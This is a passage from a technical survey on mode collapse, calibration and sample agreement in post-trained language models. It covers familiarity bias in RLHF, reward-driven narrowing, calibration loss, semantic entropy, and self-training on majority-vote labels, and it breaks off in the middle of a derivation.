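The log-probability of the answer tokens was an especially unreliable signal. Althoubi fitted a formula that combines six signals to predict correctness. For the 8B model, the weight on this log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. With the other five signals held equal, a higher log-probability therefore made the formula rate an answer as more likely to be correct without reasoning, but less likely with it. Only the 8B model showed this reversal, as the 32B model's weight was negative both with reasoning off (−0.080) and with it on (−0.379). The study gives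 no margins of error for these weights.

Althoubi's explanation is similar to the one Bahuguna gave for his answer margins. Both suggest that the answer is already settled in the reasoning before the model writes it down, so the log-probability mostly shows how firmly it was settled. Neither study tests this explanation directly, for example by changing the reasoning and measuring how the probability of the final answer changes.

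## What mode collapse is and what causes it

A model's samples can also agree because of mode collapse, in which training narrows its outputs. Engineers first used the term for image generators that kept producing only a few of the many kinds of picture in their training data. A language model with a concentrated distribution has collapsed only if it lacks variety that some reference distribution has. The reference could be the base model's distribution, the answers of a human population, or a distribution that the question specifies.

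### Three test cases

Suppose a model always answers 43 when asked for 17 + 26. The question has one correct answer, so the reference distribution puts all its probability on 43 and the model hasn't collapsed. The base model would be the wrong reference here, because if it answered 43 only 60% of the time, we would count the removal of arithmetic mistakes as collapse.

When a prompt asks for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the reference distribution gives each number a probability of 1%. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) sent this request to GPT-4o 200 times, and it answered 42 in 78% of the replies. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of the replies. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of the replies. Other post-trained models most often answered different numbers,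 such as 73 and 47.

When a theorem has several valid proofs, mode collapse should be measured against a reference distribution over the correct proofs. Suppose a base model uses three proofs, each in 10% of its attempts, and fails in the other 70%. If training raises each proof to 30%, the model succeeds far more often and still uses all three equally. But training might instead raise one proof to 80% and lower the other two to 5% each. The success rate is again 90%, but two of the proofs have become rare, so this model has collapsed.

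### Other ways for outputs to narrow

Lowering the temperature also makes samples agree more, but it leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, so the user can undo the effect by raising the temperature again. Mode collapse changes the learned probabilities, and a higher temperature often can't reverse it. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the log-probability of the top option exceeded the runner-up's by more than 14. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70–30 split would take a temperature near 17, but the software allows at most 2.

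A model that learns a fact should stop giving other answers, and this gain in certainty isn't mode collapse either. Developers may even want the same reply every time when the model is unsure. If the model gives a claim an 80% chance of being true, always replying "probably" is more helpful than replying "yes" in four runs out of five and "no" in the fifth.

Training also narrows outputs by moving probability from failed solutions to successful ones. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) separates this from collapse by looking only at solutions with a correct answer and valid reasoning. The paper also excludes standardised wording, where a model keeps all its strategies but writes each one up more uniformly. It counts only the loss of strategies that the model used to a meaningful extent before training as collapse.

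Model collapse is a separate problem in which models degrade because developers repeatedly train them on text generated by earlier models. Rare kinds of output disappear over the rounds. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports a simulation in which the smallest component of a mixture vanished when each round replaced the old data with a biased selection of generated data. Mode collapse, by contrast, can happen in a single round of training, even on text written by people.

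### Four measures

Skobelev and colleagues' measure, the chance that two independent samples match, is called the collision probability:

C(q) = Σ q(a | x)²,

where q is the model's distribution over answers. If p is the reference, the collision gap is C(q) − C(p) and the collision ratio is C(q)/C(p). A positive gap indicates mode collapse, and a negative one means the model is more varied than the reference. For the random numbers from 1 to 100, C(p) is 0.01 and C(q) is at least 0.78², or 0.61, so the ratio is at least 61. The inverse, 1/C, gives an effective number of choices, which is 100 for the reference and at most 1.6 for GPT-4o. Long texts almost never match exactly, so for program code Skobelev and colleagues replace exact matches with a similarity score between 0 and 1.

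Yu and colleagues measure variety among correct solutions by the effective number of modes,

N = exp(−Σ q(z) log q(z)),

where q(z) is the share of valid correct solutions that use strategy z. Dividing N after training by N before training gives the retention. In the example with three proofs, N starts at 3. It stays at 3 if training raises all three proofs equally, and falls to 1.5 if one proof takes 80%, a retention of 51%. Higher accuracy alone doesn't change N. The drawback is that someone has to judge which solutions share a strategy.

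The branching factor measures how many next tokens a model effectively chooses among at each step. Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, define it as the exponential of the average entropy per token, and for long outputs estimate it from M samples as

B ≈ exp(−(1/M) Σ log p(yᵢ | x) / |yᵢ|),

where |yᵢ| is the length of sample yᵢ in tokens. Small differences in B compound quickly. Over 20 tokens, a branching factor of 12 corresponds to about 4 × 10²¹ equally likely texts, and one of 1.2 to only 38. Because B counts differences in wording as well as in content, a low value doesn't necessarily mean few different answers.

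Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, uses the share of questions whose samples all fall in one group:

S = (number of questions with exactly one group) / (number of questions).

The result depends heavily on the grouping rule. With ten samples for each of 790 TruthfulQA questions, the share of questions whose responses all fell into one group was 40% when Liu grouped the responses by shared word pairs, and 79% when a program compared their meanings. A question with one well-known answer should produce a single group anyway, so the share also needs a baseline. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share was 1.0% before post-training and 28.5% after. Some of that increase may reflect more uniform wording, because both figures come from a rule that compares words.

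### The first observations in language models

In 2022, a researcher writing under the name Janus described mode collapse in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. When asked "Are bugs real?", the model almost always said there was no one answer, and it assigned many tokens a probability above 99%. When Janus changed words in the middle of a reply and let the model continue, it often returned to nearly the same closing sentence. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text turned into gibberish before the model gave any real alternatives.

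Janus also asked models for random numbers. The older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, but text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. text-davinci-002 spread its probability much more evenly when the prompt had it imitate a Python interpreter, so the narrowing depended on the prompt.

Janus at first attributed mode collapse to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and training rewards the kind they prefer. A later correction to the post said that text-davinci-002 had probably not gone through RLHF. According to OpenAI, the model was trained on the same human feedback data, but with a slightly different method. Its base model probably wasn't davinci either. The observations are therefore good early evidence of narrow outputs, but they can't show which training method caused them.

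### How a preference for familiar text narrows outputs

In RLHF, developers usually reward a model for preferred responses and penalise it for moving away from a reference model π_ref, often the base model. The trained model π should maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise.

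The solution is the reference probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. The objective can be rearranged into β[log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]. Z doesn't depend on the trained model, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if π equals π*.

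*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) adds the assumption that raters favour familiar text. The base model's log-probability serves as the measure of familiarity, so the reward becomes

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is how good the response really is, α is the strength of the familiarity bias, and ε is a term that depends only on the prompt. When this reward goes into the solution, the bias becomes exp((α/β) log π_ref), which equals π_ref raised to the power α/β. The ε term is the same for every response and cancels out. This leaves

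π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally good responses, only the first factor differs, so their probabilities have the same form as the power distribution described earlier. Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, which makes γ 6. A joke that was twice as probable as an equally good one then becomes 64 times as probable. Without the familiarity bias, γ would be 1 and the first joke would still be twice as probable.

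The researchers tested the assumption on HelpSteer, a set of responses with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two base models supplied the probabilities. However, equally correct responses can differ in quality. Clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful, so α could partly measure a sensible preference. The estimates also use log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response, so they don't give the size of γ.

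Familiarity bias can't be the whole explanation. An exponent above 1 makes the reference model's most probable answer even more probable, but never moves a different answer into first place. Janus found that text-davinci-002 ranked random numbers in an order that seemed unrelated to the older model's. Jang and colleagues also found narrowing in Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose developers describe supervised training on example responses but no RLHF.

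### Why rewarding correct answers can favour one solution

Reasoning models are often trained with a simpler reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody rates the text, so raters' preference for familiar wording can't affect the reward, but the model can still stop producing some correct solutions.

Without a penalty, the expected reward is the chance of a correct answer, so a model that always writes the same correct proof gets the same maximum score of 1 as a model that alternates among fifty correct proofs. Dymetman shows that a penalty would in principle break this tie. As its weight β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its incorrect outputs removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. If the base model used one correct proof twice as often as another, the filtered model does too. The filtered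 model is a good reference for detecting collapse because it is fully accurate and keeps every correct solution the base model could produce.

A real network usually can't match the filtered model exactly, and with a small β the objective then gives much more weight to accuracy than to variety. Dymetman gives an example with five outputs, three of them correct. One model keeps the base model's proportions among the correct outputs but makes errors 7% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on one correct output and makes errors 2% of the time. In this example, the narrower model scores better on the objective whenever β is below about 0.06.

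Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show how solutions can also drift apart during training without a penalty. In a simplified model that learns one score per outcome, the probabilities of outcomes i and j change according to

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢAᵢ − pⱼAⱼ,

where the advantage A is the outcome's reward minus the current average reward. Two correct solutions have the same advantage, but the more probable one gets a larger update because the model produces it more often. Suppose one correct solution starts at 20%, another at 10%, and a wrong answer at 70%. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 10%, the first solution is about five times as probable as the second, instead of twice.

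Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective. But the drift toward one solution slows as wrong answers become rare, because the reward for a correct answer is then only slightly above the average. Training could therefore stop long before the second solution disappears.

They also tested a fix that divides each reward by how often its outcome occurs. In a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO ended up mostly in one region, while the corrected version covered all four. This supports their explanation, although a grid is far simpler than written reasoning.

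Yu and colleagues measured the effect by training two Qwen2.5 language models on 8,000 problems with six reward-based methods. Every trained model with a reported result lost some variety among correct strategies, but kept 84% to 99.9% of the effective number of modes. One method reduced the average entropy per token almost to zero, yet the smaller model still kept 84% and the larger one 86%. Low token entropy is therefore weak evidence that correct strategies have disappeared. The researchers ran each method only once per model and used another model to judge whether the reasoning was valid.

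### Which stage of training removes the variety

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much outputs differed in meaning at each stage of Olmo 3's post-training and averaged the results over 15 tasks. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Training on example responses | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
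| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think, the reasoning version, was first trained on solutions from only two other models, and it lost most of its variety at that stage. Instruct's examples came from more sources, and it lost less variety than Think in the first stage but more during preference training. Switching off Think's written reasoning didn't restore the variety.

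RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept nearly all their variety. They were also much less accurate, scoring 50% to 61% on GSM8K against 93% for Think, so some of their variety came from mistakes. Removing mistakes explains more of the lost variety on some tasks than on others. Narrowing among correct outputs accounted for 83% of the loss on IFEval, 57% to 64% on math, and under 10% on HumanEval, where most of the loss came from removing mistakes.

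Liu's results vary by model family. In Zephyr, a version of Mistral-7B, the share of questions with a single group of answers rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after training on examples and 4.0% after preference training. In Tulu-3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that went through similar stages, the share was 0.5% after preference training.

Jang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that instruction training itself causes narrowing. They asked models to sample from five stated distributions and measured the distance between the requested and actual distributions, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The average distance was 0.20 for the Qwen2.5 base model, 0.54 for its instruction-tuned version, and 0.17 for a version that had continued training on code without instructions. They also added different amounts of the instruction-tuning weight changes to the base model, keeping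 the prompt fixed. The distance rose from 0.20 with no change to 0.46 with the full change and 0.52 with 125% of it.

Even base models failed at some of these tasks, so the tendency doesn't begin with post-training. Yang and Holtzman suggest that post-training mainly steers a model onto narrow paths that already exist in its base model. They measured a branching factor of about 12 for Llama base models and 1.2 for aligned ones. When they started a base model's response with words typical of an aligned model, its branching factor fell faster than when it continued its own text. This shows that such paths exist, but they may not account for the whole difference between base and aligned models.

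### Whether the narrowing is reversible

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities, instead of a single joke. A collapsed model gives the most typical reply to each request, and the most typical reply to a request for five jokes is a varied list. In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from ordinary prompting and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety.

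Jang and colleagues got a similar result on their sampling tasks. When they asked GPT-4o for one sample at a time, the average distance from the requested distribution was between 0.43 and 0.52, even with prompts designed to help. When they asked it to write out the distribution or a list of examples, the distance was 0.03. But the prompts in these tasks stated the distribution. On 100 opinion-survey questions where the prompt didn't state it, the distance from real respondents' answers was 0.22 when the model described the distribution and 0.46 when it answered as one imagined respondent at a time. The model had information about the spread of opinion that its individual answers didn't reflect.

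Further training can also restore variety. In September 2026, Skobelev and colleagues reported fine-tuning four small post-trained models on real answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could make the ratio worse, and one model's rose to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

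On programming problems, two of the models began with more varied solutions than people had written and two with less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four closer to the human level. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q),

so a model that matches the target distribution closely must also have nearly the right amount of variety. For example, a divergence of 0.01 allows a collision gap of at most 0.1.

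These results are evidence that neither language models nor fine-tuning inherently causes mode collapse. They don't show that preference or reward training would preserve variety, because the fine-tuning only imitated samples from the target. The remedy also requires thousands of such samples, which exist for opinion surveys but not for a question that nobody has answered yet.

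## How mode collapse weakens agreement as evidence of correctness

Mode collapse makes a model's samples agree more often, but it doesn't necessarily make a majority vote less accurate. If the most probable answer to each question stays the same, a vote over enough samples returns the same answers as before, so it is equally accurate. But agreement becomes a worse guide to which of those answers to trust. If training changes the most probable answer to a question, the result of the vote changes too.

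### When the leading answer stays the same

In the example with five answers, an exponent of 4 on the answer masses raised the correct answer, A, from 0.40 to 0.75. If B were correct on a second question with the same masses, the exponent would still raise A to 0.75 and would lower B from 0.30 to 0.24, because the calculation uses only the masses.

Suppose that before mode collapse, a calibrated model gives its leading answer a 40% probability on each of 100 questions. The leading answer is then correct on about 40 of them. After the collapse, the same answers make up about 75% of the samples, but they are still correct on only about 40 questions. Anyone who treated agreement between samples as the probability of a correct answer would overestimate that probability by about 35 percentage points.

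The same exponent affects some questions much more than others. Suppose one question has two answers with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, and another has a leading answer at 0.45 and eleven others at 0.05 each. An exponent of 4 raises the first question's leading answer only to 0.54, but the second's to 0.998. If the model was calibrated before the collapse, the first answer was slightly more likely to be right, yet the second now gets far more agreement. An engineer with some marked questions could work out that an agreement of 0.75 means a 40% chance of being right, but adjusting for that would not remove these differences between questions.

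Ding found that gpt-4.1 agreed with itself more than gpt-4.1-mini did, at about the same accuracy. This kind of collapse could explain the difference, but so could other causes, and there is no base model for comparison.

### What ten samples can no longer show

When each question has two possible answers, raising the answer probabilities to an exponent and rescaling them to sum to one doesn't change how the questions rank by the probability of their most likely answer. But a small set of samples may not show that ranking if the exponent is high, such as 12.

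| Leading mass before | Leading mass after | Ten samples unanimous before | Ten samples unanimous after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.992 | 0.6% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 0.999998 | 5.6% | almost 100% |

Suppose that before mode collapse, the model's most probable answer had a probability of 0.75 on one question and 0.60 on another. Agreement among ten samples would then have been higher on the first question 73% of the time, counting ties as half. After the collapse, this falls to 54%, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. If the model was calibrated before the collapse and both kinds of question are equally common, a unanimous answer is now right about 68% of the time, and the samples don't show whether its chance of being right is 60% or 75%.

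Drawing more samples helps only slowly. For the 0.60 question, it would take about 300 samples to have a 90% chance of seeing even one answer that differs from the most probable one. For the other question, a different answer would appear about once in 530,000 samples. The top answers' probabilities still differ between the two questions, so someone who can read them directly could rank the questions without drawing any samples.

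An exponent of 12 gives gaps of 4.9 and 13.2 between the log-probabilities of the two answers. Jang and colleagues measured larger gaps, above 14, on some of their sampling tasks.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Researchers knew that post-training could damage calibration well before most of the recent work on agreement. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated and that training on human feedback made its calibration much worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report as evidence that calibration can worsen even as accuracy improves. The paper attributes part of the problem to the conversational format, because instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

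The pattern also appears in newer models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but raised the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the models' usual chat format added another 2.7 points to the calibration error.

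Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why base models tend to be calibrated. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.70 on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could predict the text better by lowering that probability whenever it was 0.70. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would improve its predictions. They assume that pretraining finds such improvements if they are easy enough to learn. For an adjustment to be easy to learn, the model must be able to predict its own spread of answers before it writes the first word, which is plausible for a trivia question but not for a long calculation.

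Training for reward doesn't create the same pressure. If each answer's probability in the five-answer example is its true chance of being correct, a model that samples in proportion to these probabilities is right 28% of the time, while one that always gives the leading answer is right 40% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore favours a model whose samples all agree, even though the answer they agree on is more likely to be wrong than right.

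A comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues fits this account. They estimated answer masses from 50 samples per question for Mistral-7B and two post-trained versions, and measured how well calibrated those masses were. The base model and the version trained only on example responses were better calibrated than the version that also had preference training, which was significantly miscalibrated. Training on examples still rewards accurate prediction of text, whereas preference training doesn't.

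Agreement can also be too low. When base models reasoned step by step on GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small lead, so rejecting answers with low agreement would have discarded many correct ones. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step also had too little agreement on GSM8K, but too much on harder math problems.

### How often all samples say the same thing

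Liu measured how often collapse removes all visible disagreement by grouping ten sampled responses to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. One method merges responses that share enough pairs of adjacent characters, and it put all ten in a single group on 40% of the questions. The other uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and merges responses whose numbers are similar. It put all ten in a single group on 79% of the questions. On 322 questions, the first method produced several groups and the second only one, so at least by the second method, the responses differed in wording but not in meaning.

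There are good reasons to doubt both percentages. On a subset of 200 questions, the character method found a single group of answers for 28.5%, but grouping by mutual implication, the standard method for semantic entropy, found one for only 6% to 9%. Mutual implication probably finds too few single groups, because long answers each add different details and so rarely imply each other. Two embedding models found a single group for 78% and 92% of 50 questions, but the numbers of groups they found per question were almost uncorrelated, at 0.03. Liu treats the two high percentages as independent confirmation, but if both models were detecting the same uniformity, they should have found it on mostly the same questions. In a sensitivity check on the main results, the share of single-group questions rises from 28% to 55% as the threshold for merging responses goes from 0.3 to 0.5, although raising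 the threshold makes merging stricter and should lower the share.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the percentages, because Liu used the same character method for every model. The table shows results for the 200 questions.

| Model | Questions with one group | Average groups among ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 28.5% | 3.58 |
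| Llama-3.2-3B, post-trained | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Zephyr's base model | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Zephyr after example training | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr after preference training | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tulu-3's base model | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu-3 after example training | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu-3 after preference training and reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Post-training clearly reduced variety in Qwen3-14B, but the effect was much smaller in the other families. Mistral-7B-Instruct had no more single-group questions than Qwen's base model. A user therefore can't assume that a post-trained model has collapsed as far as Qwen3-14B, and has to measure each model separately.

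Liu attributes the collapse mainly to preference training, since that is where most of Zephyr's single-group questions appeared. But the drop in Zephyr's average number of groups was split more evenly, with 0.65 lost during example training and 0.62 during preference training. Tulu-3 regained some variety in its later stages and ended close to its base model. Qwen had the largest loss, but its developers haven't released the intermediate versions needed to trace it to a stage. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2 on sampling from stated distributions and found that its error grew with every stage. Its average distance from the requested distribution rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after example training, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

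The share of questions with a single group also depends on response length. Liu limited responses to 40 tokens in the main comparison. On 50 questions, raising the limit to 100 tokens cut Qwen's share of single-group questions from 32% to 10%, and 200 tokens cut it to 8%. Part of this drop occurs simply because longer texts share fewer characters. Five of the 16 questions with a single group at 40 tokens still had a single group at both longer limits.

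### What remains informative when every sample agrees

Semantic entropy is always zero on single-group questions, so its AUROC on them must be exactly 0.5. The empirical findings are how many such questions there are and whether any other signal distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones on them.

Liu tested token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over a greedy response. It can differ between two questions even when each question's samples all agree. On single-group questions its AUROC was 0.603, better than chance but too weak to rely on. Across all 790 questions its AUROC was 0.599, compared with 0.548 for semantic entropy with character grouping. Liu had another language model mark the answers. Marking them by word overlap instead lowered token entropy's score to 0.571.

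After preference training, Zephyr's token entropy was 66% of the base model's. This may explain why token entropy is still somewhat informative, although it can also reflect a choice between two phrasings of the same answer.

Mode collapse doesn't fully explain semantic entropy's poor performance on TruthfulQA. Even on questions where the answers formed more than one group, so there was disagreement to measure, semantic entropy scored only 0.572, slightly below token entropy's 0.587. TruthfulQA targets misconceptions, so systematic error probably accounts for much of the poor performance.

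On GSM8K, the highest token entropy in a response predicted errors much better, with an AUROC of 0.724. Answering only the half of the questions with the lowest average entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. Response length predicted errors even better, with an AUROC of 0.849, probably because it reflected how difficult the question was. Selecting half of the questions by length raised accuracy to 96.0%, and combining length with entropy barely improved the results.

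### Wrong order and wrong shape

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) define two kinds of error in a model's next-token probabilities. In an order error, the model ranks an invalid token above a valid one. In a shape error, it gives too much probability to a few valid tokens and leaves the other valid tokens in a long tail with invalid ones. The researchers studied tasks with many valid responses, such as naming a random city, for which GPT-5.5 repeatedly gave Valparaíso, Chile.

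When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked for a random US state, only the shape of its probability distribution was wrong. When sampling was limited at each step to as many top-ranked tokens as there were valid choices, and the temperature was suitable, the model produced every state equally often and nothing invalid. The same procedure didn't restore full variety for random digits, so the order of the tokens was wrong there too.

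Raising the temperature alone can't fix a shape error because it also moves probability to invalid tokens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a limit for a simplified model in which every valid token ranks above every invalid one and probability falls by a constant factor from one rank to the next. If nearly all responses have to be valid, the model's effective coverage is at most about 1/2ᵐ of the valid responses, where m is the number of steps with more than one valid choice. With ten such steps, that is about one in a thousand.

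Their experiments don't compare right and wrong answers, but the same distinction applies to voting. Ranking the answers in the wrong order changes the result of a vote, while getting only the shape of the distribution wrong makes the agreement misleading. It also matters whether responses or answers are being ranked, because sharpening the distribution over whole responses moved B ahead of A in the example with five answers. The familiarity bias described earlier also acts on whole responses, so it could change which answer wins a vote.

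### Wrong answers that win despite a probable correct one

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for errors in which the correct answer had substantial probability just before the model answered. They gave 3,000 short trivia questions to each of nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models and added up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin an accepted answer. If this sum was at least 0.2 and the model's greedy answer was wrong, they called the error a commitment failure. The calculation requires knowing the correct answer, so it can be used to study errors but not to predict them.

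For one question, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The first tokens "Saint", "St" and "C" had a combined probability of about 0.49, but greedy decoding began with "Moscow" because the beginning of that word had a probability of 0.31, higher than any one of the three. In a case like this, the correct answer may still have the highest total probability across its different wordings, and a vote over sampled answers could recover it.

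Commitment failures made up 16% of errors in the smallest models and up to 47% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. These figures overstate how often the model had the right answer available, because in about 80% of the cases the first token matched the correct answer and the rest of the response did not. A model that answers "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith" put probability on "Adam", but that is poor evidence that it favoured Smith. The stricter cases, in which even the first token was wrong, made up 3% to 10% of errors.

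In these stricter cases, the wrong first token became more probable as instruction-tuned models got larger, rising from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. In base models, its probability stayed near 0.30 at every size. Instruction tuning also seems to have changed why the correct answer lost. In small models and base models, it often lost because its probability was split among several forms. In the largest instruction-tuned models, nearly all of its probability was on one form, but a wrong token had even more. On average, that wrong token had 1.45 times the probability of all correct first tokens together in the largest Llama and 1.65 times in the largest Qwen. Grouping the forms of the correct answer wouldn't reverse such a lead, so voting would be unlikely to help.

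Yeom and colleagues compared the errors of a base model and its instruction-tuned version and found that the two don't fail on the same questions. This is indirect evidence that training changes how a model ranks answers. A direct test would follow the same questions through training and count how often the most probable answer changes.

### A training method that creates false agreement

*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (Jukić and Titov, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the training method affects agreement. Jukić and Titov studied self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions. One copy of the model writes a solution to a math problem. At each step, a second copy, which also sees a verified solution, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards those of the second.

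The second copy can assign a high probability to a step because it has the solution. The first copy may be unable to infer that step from the problem, but training still pushes it to assign the same high probability. The standard objective, forward KL, weights each token by the second copy's probability, q. Jukić and Titov's objective uses √(pq) instead, where p is the first copy's probability. If q is 0.9 and p is 0.01, the weight is about 0.09 instead of 0.9. Jukić and Titov also penalise the model for moving too far from a recent version of itself.

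The two methods did about equally well on held-out problems from the training source. Forward KL raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 61.4% to 84.1%, and the new objective raised it to 82.7%. On four other math tests, forward KL lowered average accuracy from 51.9% to 43.8%, while the new objective raised it to 60.5%.

The methods also had opposite effects on the value of agreement as evidence of correctness. Jukić and Titov drew 16 solutions to each problem from these other tests and looked at cases where more than 60% of the solutions agreed. As agreement rose above that level, the accuracy of the majority answer climbed from 60% to 89% with the new objective but fell from 53% to 43% with forward KL. When the majority answer was wrong, strong agreement on it was most common with forward KL and least common with the new objective. Because this second comparison includes only wrong majority answers,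 the difference in accuracy between the methods can't explain it as easily.

Forward KL's lower accuracy on the other tests doesn't prove that it changed which answers were most probable, because sharpening also lowers the accuracy of single samples on questions where the most probable answer was already wrong. The falling accuracy at high agreement is harder to explain by sharpening, which would keep two-answer questions in the same order of agreement. Forward KL may have made some wrong answers the most probable, but Jukić and Titov didn't compare the most probable answers before and after training.

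### Why post-trained models can still show a steadier link

Zenn and Geiping found a mostly positive link between probability and correctness across questions in post-trained models and a more mixed one in base models. They call this somewhat surprising because base models are usually thought to be better calibrated, but a poorly calibrated model can still rank its answers well. Suppose a post-trained model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.99 on easy questions and 0.95 on hard ones, and is right on 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones. It is badly overconfident, especially on the hard questions, but its more probable answers are still more often correct.

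The studies also measured different quantities. Zenn and Geiping used sequence probability, which depends on the exact wording, while Nakkiran and colleagues used answer mass. Suppose a base model's correct answer to an easy question has an answer mass of 0.90, split evenly over nine phrasings, and its wrong answer to a hard question has an answer mass of 0.40, all in one phrasing. The correct answer ranks higher by answer mass, but the wrong one ranks higher by sequence probability, at 0.40 against 0.10. If post-training then teaches the model to use one standard phrasing, the correct answer's sequence probability rises to 0.90 and it ranks higher on both measures. Losing varied wording would therefore make sequence probability a better signal of correctness, even if losing varied answers made agreement less useful.

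Nobody has tested whether this explains Zenn and Geiping's result, but Yeom and colleagues' data suggest that wording narrows in this way. When the first token of an answer was wrong, the most probable form of the correct answer held 99% of the correct answer's total first-token probability in the largest instruction-tuned Llama. In the base model of the same size, it held 81%.

Much of the difference also came from IFEval, where correlations were small and positive for post-trained models but often strongly negative for base models. Base models have not been trained to follow instructions, so their typical responses may often ignore the requested format. On MATH-500, the correlation was large and positive for both kinds of model.

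Yeom and colleagues found that signs of correctness also appeared earlier in post-trained models. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal state, before it had written anything, whether it would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The classifier's AUROC was higher for the instruction-tuned version than for the base version at all four sizes they compared, by 0.08 on average. They also report AUROCs of 0.97 or more for instruction-tuned models, against 0.56 to 0.75 for base models, but those figures use the probability of the correct option, and a user wouldn't know which option is correct.

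## Training a model on its own majority answers

Rewarding a model for correct answers normally requires a reference answer to each question. If agreement among the model's sampled answers is a sign of correctness, the majority answer could replace the reference answer, and the model could learn from questions that nobody has answered. This often works well at first, but the training directly raises agreement, whether or not the answers are correct.

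### How a vote becomes a reward

Zuo and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), because they trained on the test questions themselves, without the reference answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) called it self-rewarded training and mostly used separate training questions. Each round has four steps:

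1. Draw several responses to each question in a batch. Shafayat and colleagues drew 32 responses to each of 16 questions.
2. Count the final answers and use the majority answer as the label.
3. Give each response a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Adjust the model so that rewarded responses become more probable and the others less probable.

The next round starts from the adjusted model, so a question's label can change during training.

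Suppose eight responses to a question give A five times, B twice and C once. Responses that end in A, the majority answer, get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average reward is 0.625. In the simplest version of the update, each response is weighted by its reward minus this average, which is 0.375 for responses ending in A and −0.625 for the others. If C is the correct answer, the update lowers the probability of the one correct response, giving it the same negative weight as each response ending in B.

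### One question taken alone

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) work out what repeated rounds do to a single question. They use the same kind of objective as preference training, with the vote as the reward and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model. If the majority answer has mass p before a round, the optimum for that round is

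p* = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

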